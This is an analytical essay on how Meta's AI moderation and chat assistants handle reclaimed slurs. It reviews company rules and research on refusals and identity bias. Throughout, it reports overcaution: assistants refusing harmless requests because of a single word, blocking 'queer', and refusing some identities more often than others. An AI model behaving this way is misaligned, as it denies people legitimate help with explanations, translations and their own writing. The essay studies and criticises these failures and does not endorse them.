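Meta is relying less on human reviewers just as the tests suggest that doubtful posts need them. Meta (2026) announced in March that it will introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years and use fewer outside vendors, who supply many of its moderators. People will still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals from users whose accounts Meta has disabled, but Meta's examples do not include decisions about a single deleted post. Meta also says that the systems can adapt to niche subcultures and slang, but the test results it gives concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation.

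The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports, citing the Financial Times, that language models have already replaced about half of human moderation requests at Meta. The company plans to raise that to more than 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals. These decisions are a sensible source of difficult cases, but they include reviewers' mistakes, such as the failed second appeal over the Arabic post.

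In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that the change had been "a mess". *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints that the systems struggle with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and wrongly take down posts, and that users find it harder than before to get a mistake corrected. Some moderation teams have lost half or two-thirds of their staff, according to a Guardian passage quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026).

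Meta replied that users can appeal and that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. If these figures are right, the systems have not simply become more lenient or more strict. But the figures are averages over many kinds of content, so the systems could still do worse on reclaimed slurs. Suppose human reviewers make 10,000 mistakes on 100,000 posts and the models make 8,700. If 1,000 of the posts contain reclaimed slurs, mistakes on those could double from 200 to 400 as long as mistakes on the rest fell from 9,800 to 8,300. The employees' complaints and Meta's figures could therefore both be accurate.

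CyberWell, a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, submitted *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* to the Oversight Board as a public comment in October 2026. The comment warns that coded language, jokes and disclaimers can lead a model to classify hateful posts as harmless. People who reclaim slurs have the opposite problem, since their harmless posts look hateful. Giving more weight to friendly context would help them but would also make the model easier to fool, so the Board should ask Meta how often its models flag harmless posts with slurs and how often they miss hateful ones.

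## Chat assistants asked to discuss, translate or use slurs

A chat assistant writes text itself, while a platform's filter classifies text written by other people. The assistant's information about the user comes mainly from the conversation. If the friend outside the bar asks an assistant to fix the punctuation in "The [slur]s are out tonight", it may have no thread, profile or list of followers to help it interpret the sentence. But unlike a filter, it can ask him who will read the post.

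### Four requests

| Request | Example | Does the user's group matter? | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the word | A father asks what the f-word in his son's group chat means | No | Refusing, or leaving out who may use the word |
| Translate or quote it | A woman needs an English version of threats she received, for the police | No | Making the threats sound milder |
| Edit the user's own writing | A drag queen wants a shorter caption that keeps the slur | Yes, on most theories | Replacing the slur with "gay people" |
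| Address the user with it | A gay man asks the assistant to greet him with the f-word | Yes | Insulting someone who meant something else |

To explain or translate a slur, the assistant only has to mention it. In an explanation, the assistant can usually write "the f-word" without losing anything, which also respects Anderson and Lepore's view that slurs offend even inside quotation marks.

Translation needs more precision. If the assistant translates the slur in a threat as "gay woman", the police won't see the contempt and may miss the motive. In a friendly greeting, a literal translation can make a friend sound like a bigot, because the closest English slur may have no reclaimed use. A short note on how the original word is used would prevent both mistakes.

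### Can an assistant reclaim a slur?

An assistant belongs to no group that a slur targets. If Ritchie is right that the friendly sense contains an implicit "we", an assistant can't use that sense, because it can't include itself in "we gay men". Jeshion bases insular reclamation on discrimination that the speakers share, which an assistant has not experienced. A ban that exempts group members would not exempt an assistant either. But outsiders may also use "queer", so an assistant can call a film festival queer without reclaiming anything.

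Theories about the speaker's act give an assistant slightly more room to use slurs. If a gay user complains that his manager called him a slur, the assistant could repeat the word to mock the manager, as a person outside the group could, though Andy Dick's joke went badly even with an obvious target. On Popa-Wyatt's theory, an assistant may lack the social power to put anyone down with a slur, but it also can't reclaim one, because members of the targeted group do that together.

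The best argument for greeting the gay man with the f-word is that he asked for it and nobody else will read it. Cepollaro and López de Sa would let some close outsiders use reclaimed slurs. But friends usually earn that permission over years, and the same request could come from a man who despises himself for being gay. An assistant can be warm to either man without the word, so declining this request does less harm than declining the other three.

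### Whose words are they?

When an assistant edits or ghostwrites, the words are the user's, so it may not matter that the assistant can't reclaim a slur. A secretary who types "We won last night" for a footballer is not claiming to have played. By the same reasoning, an implied "we" in the drag queen's caption refers to the drag queen's own group, whoever typed it. A straight copy-editor can correct the slurs in a gay novelist's dialogue without directing them at anyone.

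This is convincing for editing, where the user has already chosen the word, but less so if the user asks for a funny Pride caption and the assistant adds the f-word unprompted. The user can still adopt the word by posting it, but on Bolinger's theory the signal comes from choosing the slur over "gay", and the assistant made that choice. A reasonable rule would be for the assistant to keep a slur that the user supplied but not introduce one.

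The argument also has a limit, because an assistant that makes a bigot's insult more cutting has helped him hurt someone, even though the words are just as much his own. Whether the assistant should help therefore depends on the text's likely effect as well as on whose words they are.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

OpenAI publishes its rules for assistants in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. For example, if a user asks to be roasted, the assistant should generally comply despite a default against abuse.

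The man who wants a greeting with the f-word may not be in the same position, because the February 2025 version had a separate rule, "Avoid hateful content directed at protected groups", according to the list in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The roast example does not settle whether a slur the user requests falls under that rule, or whether it would count as hateful at all.

Under the 2025 version, assistants should also comply with requests to transform restricted or sensitive content. Translating and editing are transformations, so this rule supports helping the woman with the threats and the drag queen with the caption. But slurs may not count as sensitive content, since the examples in Mowshowitz's list are erotica and gore. OpenAI updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern teenagers, false premises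 and the assistant's own capabilities.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) gives the company's assistant, Claude, the broader aim of being helpful "while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical, or deceptive". That aim supports helping the drag queen, but someone who thinks outsiders should never write the word could also appeal to it.

OpenAI argues for explicit rules because, if the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide what to refuse and people could not debate those decisions. Anthropic thinks that thoroughly explaining its intentions and reasons makes training more likely to produce good values. With an explicit rule on reclaimed slurs, the people affected can object to it, as the Oversight Board did with Meta's. Explaining the reasons may work better for a greeting that no rule covers. Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always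 behave as these documents describe.

### Refusals caused by a single word

No published study has measured how often assistants grant these four requests when the slur is reclaimed. The closest evidence comes from research on harmless requests that contain sensitive words.

Current assistants do very well on the classic tests of such requests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on them and found scores close to the maximum. This is progress, but a high average could hide failures on slurs if only a few of the prompts contain one.

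Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, measured the effect of individual words in eight open models. They did this in three steps:

1. They added a harmful word such as "bomb" or a neutral one such as "garden" to the end of the same prompt, and recorded the model's internal state just before it began to answer.
2. They averaged the difference between the two states over 96 prompts and 24 pairs of words. This gave them a direction, a pattern of internal change that the harmful words had in common. Adding more of this pattern to a model's state made it refuse more often, and subtracting it made the model refuse less often.
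3. They added other words to prompts and measured how far each one moved the state in that direction. For one model, Qwen3.5-4B, they did this with 71,583 words.

Slurs were among the words that moved Qwen3.5-4B's state furthest towards refusal, along with sexual terms and words for violent crimes. "Bomb" and "gun" ranked lower. Zhang and colleagues also made a version of the list based on harmless prompts that the model almost always answered. When they added the top ten words from that version to 20 more such prompts, refusals were 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. In nearly all the refusals, the model treated the extra word as part of the request.

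A father who asks about the f-word has to include it, so a model with this tendency might refuse him because of the word rather than the question. The experiment doesn't show how often that would happen, because the ten added words had nothing to do with the prompts and the 37 points are an average across all of them. The largest of the eight models has 27 billion parameters, and the study included none of the commercial assistants most people use. A direct test could ask each model to explain, translate and edit the same sentences twice, once with the slur and once with its neutral counterpart.

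An assistant that agrees to explain a word can still explain it badly. Denitto and Savoldi (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, asked four models to define queer slang, including reclaimed words such as "queer" and "butch". They checked 200 of the definitions from two of the models by hand:

| | Correct, word alone | Correct, with an example sentence and a prompt about queer slang |
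|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 64% | 90% |

Without context, the models often gave the everyday meaning of words like "bear", so the father has good reason to paste in the whole message. However, the study changed the prompt as well as adding a sentence, so the added sentence may explain only part of the improvement.

Some definitions gave the core meaning but left out that a word was reclaimed, or that it could hurt people when outsiders used it. This is a serious omission for a slur, because if the father learns only that his son's friends use the word affectionately, he might use it with them himself. Denitto and Savoldi excluded vulgar terms from part of their list, so their results may be too optimistic for the harshest slurs.

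### Assistants that avoid queer subjects

Refusing to use "queer" is the clearest mistake an assistant can make with a reclaimed word, because outsiders may use it under almost any theory of reclamation. QueerAF's *AI systems are censoring queer content and reducing LGBTQIA+ visibility* (2026) reports that AI systems have started to block the word because of its history as a slur, but gives no figures for how often. The newsletter Queer Science Lab describes one case in which Microsoft's Copilot would not make an image of "a queer person".

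Such a refusal may not come from the language model, because a chat product can also run a separate filter on the user's request or the model's answer. Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, researchers at the Dutch institute CWI and the University of Amsterdam, write that moderation systems often flag "queer" and "lesbian" as inappropriate even in neutral or positive contexts. If a developer adds such a filter to an assistant, the assistant will refuse requests that the filter wrongly flags, even if the model would have handled them correctly.

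An assistant can also answer and still give a poor account of queer life. *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025) describes a workshop in which 13 queer artists used GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 3 and struggled with both tools' built-in assumptions about what is normal. A group of 13 volunteers can show what kinds of problems occur but not how common they are. QueerAF also announced its own finding that popular models treat trans existence as a legal or medical issue in 94% of their responses. That figure is hard to interpret without seeing the questions, since a question about hospital care should get a medical answer.

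It is also unclear how queer slang affects an assistant's tone. *Guardrails, not Guidance* (Tint, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and found that replies to prompts containing queer slang expressed more negative emotion than replies to comparable prompts in heteronormative language, which treats being straight as the norm. But heteronormative prompts could themselves trigger the models' safety mechanisms, so the difference in tone might partly reflect guarded answers to those prompts, as well as hostile replies to the slang.

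Explaining a slur's history is also difficult. QueerAF cites the researchers Pierson and Tait, who warn that AI systems treat a gap in the archives as missing data, whereas a historian might suspect that someone erased or hid the record. People who used a word among themselves in secret had good reason not to write it down, so an assistant that relies on surviving documents could date the friendly use much too late or describe only the insult.

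### When users say who they are

A user who wants help with a reclaimed slur may say that he is gay. Several studies have tested how a user's stated identity changes an assistant's answers, but none used slurs that the user was reclaiming.

*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) has the most encouraging result. It compared answers to mental-health questions asked with no stated identity, an LGBTQIA+ identity or a straight one, and found no refusals in any version. But some replies dwelt on identity for no good reason. One user had mentioned only her gender, but the reply treated her as bisexual and turned her whole problem into one about sexuality.

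In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found a larger effect. They asked two models to complete sentences from Wikipedia, and half of the requests began with a short description of the user. Among these, Gemma 3 failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for users who claimed to be Black than for users who claimed to be white. The other model, from the Qwen family, never refused.

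It is misleading to call most of these failures refusals. Of Gemma's 1,743 failures across all versions of the request, only 38 were explicit refusals, and the rest were evasions such as asking for the full prompt. Users who said they were white got the most explicit refusals, 15. Black users would still have had to ask again more often, which is unfair, but their higher failure rate is weak evidence that the model treated their requests as dangerous.

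*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) gave the identity to the model instead of the user, telling 16 open models to adopt one of 15 personas and then do tasks such as rating how offensive a text was. On average, the models wrongly refused 14.7% of requests with a Black persona, 12.3% with a white one and 4.2% with an able-bodied one. The similar rates for the Black and white personas suggest that mentioning race at all caused many of the refusals.

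Some of the newer models almost never refused requests to rate offensiveness. Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of them, compared with 87% for Llama 2 13B. But Gemma 2 9B refused 13%, far more than the older Gemma models.

To judge whether a slur is reclaimed, an assistant has to consider both who is speaking and whom the words are about. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*. They asked five models for jokes told by a member of one group about a member of another, then swapped the two groups. Some of the 80 request templates were friendly and others were openly malicious. The table shows the difference in refusal rates, in percentage points, for the sexual orientation and race pairs with the widest gaps.

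| Model | Straight speaker joking about a gay person, minus the reverse | White speaker joking about a Black person, minus the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0 | 16.3 |
| GPT-4o | 37.5 | 43.8 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 41.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 | 25.0 |

All the gaps except Grok's 5-point gap were statistically significant. These models, which developers have since replaced, could change their answers depending on who was speaking. Handling reclaimed slurs requires that ability, but it also requires much more. A gay man's joke about a straight man is not a reclaimed use, and a model that is simply more lenient with gay speakers would also help a gay man demean a gay colleague.

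Kim and colleagues think a model should refuse malicious jokes equally when the speaker and listener swap places, but may fairly judge other remarks differently depending on who makes them. Their second experiment suggests that the models used identity too crudely to make this distinction. The models called the intention malicious 73.1% of the time when a white speaker told a Black listener jokes about Chinese people, but 44.3% of the time when the Black person told the white person the same jokes. Neither person was Chinese in either case.

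How often an assistant complies with a harmful request also depends on the target's identity. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that every model it tested complied more often with harmful requests about heterosexual people than about people of any other sexual orientation. Among the genders tested, all the models except GPT-4o complied least often when the target was a trans man or a trans woman. A test of assistants should therefore include derogatory requests about each group as well as reclaimed uses of slurs.

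An assistant cannot verify what users say about themselves. This hardly matters for explanations and translations, because anyone may need them. A user who falsely claims to belong to the group gains little from help with editing, since they already have the sentence and could post it without help. Neither an assistant nor a filter should treat a claim to be gay as an excuse for a threat or an attack on gay people as a group.

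If the assistant is unsure about the bar post, it can ask where the man plans to share it, which is less intrusive than asking about his sexuality. Knowing that the post is for a group chat with his friends would also be more useful for predicting how readers will take the word than knowing that he is gay.
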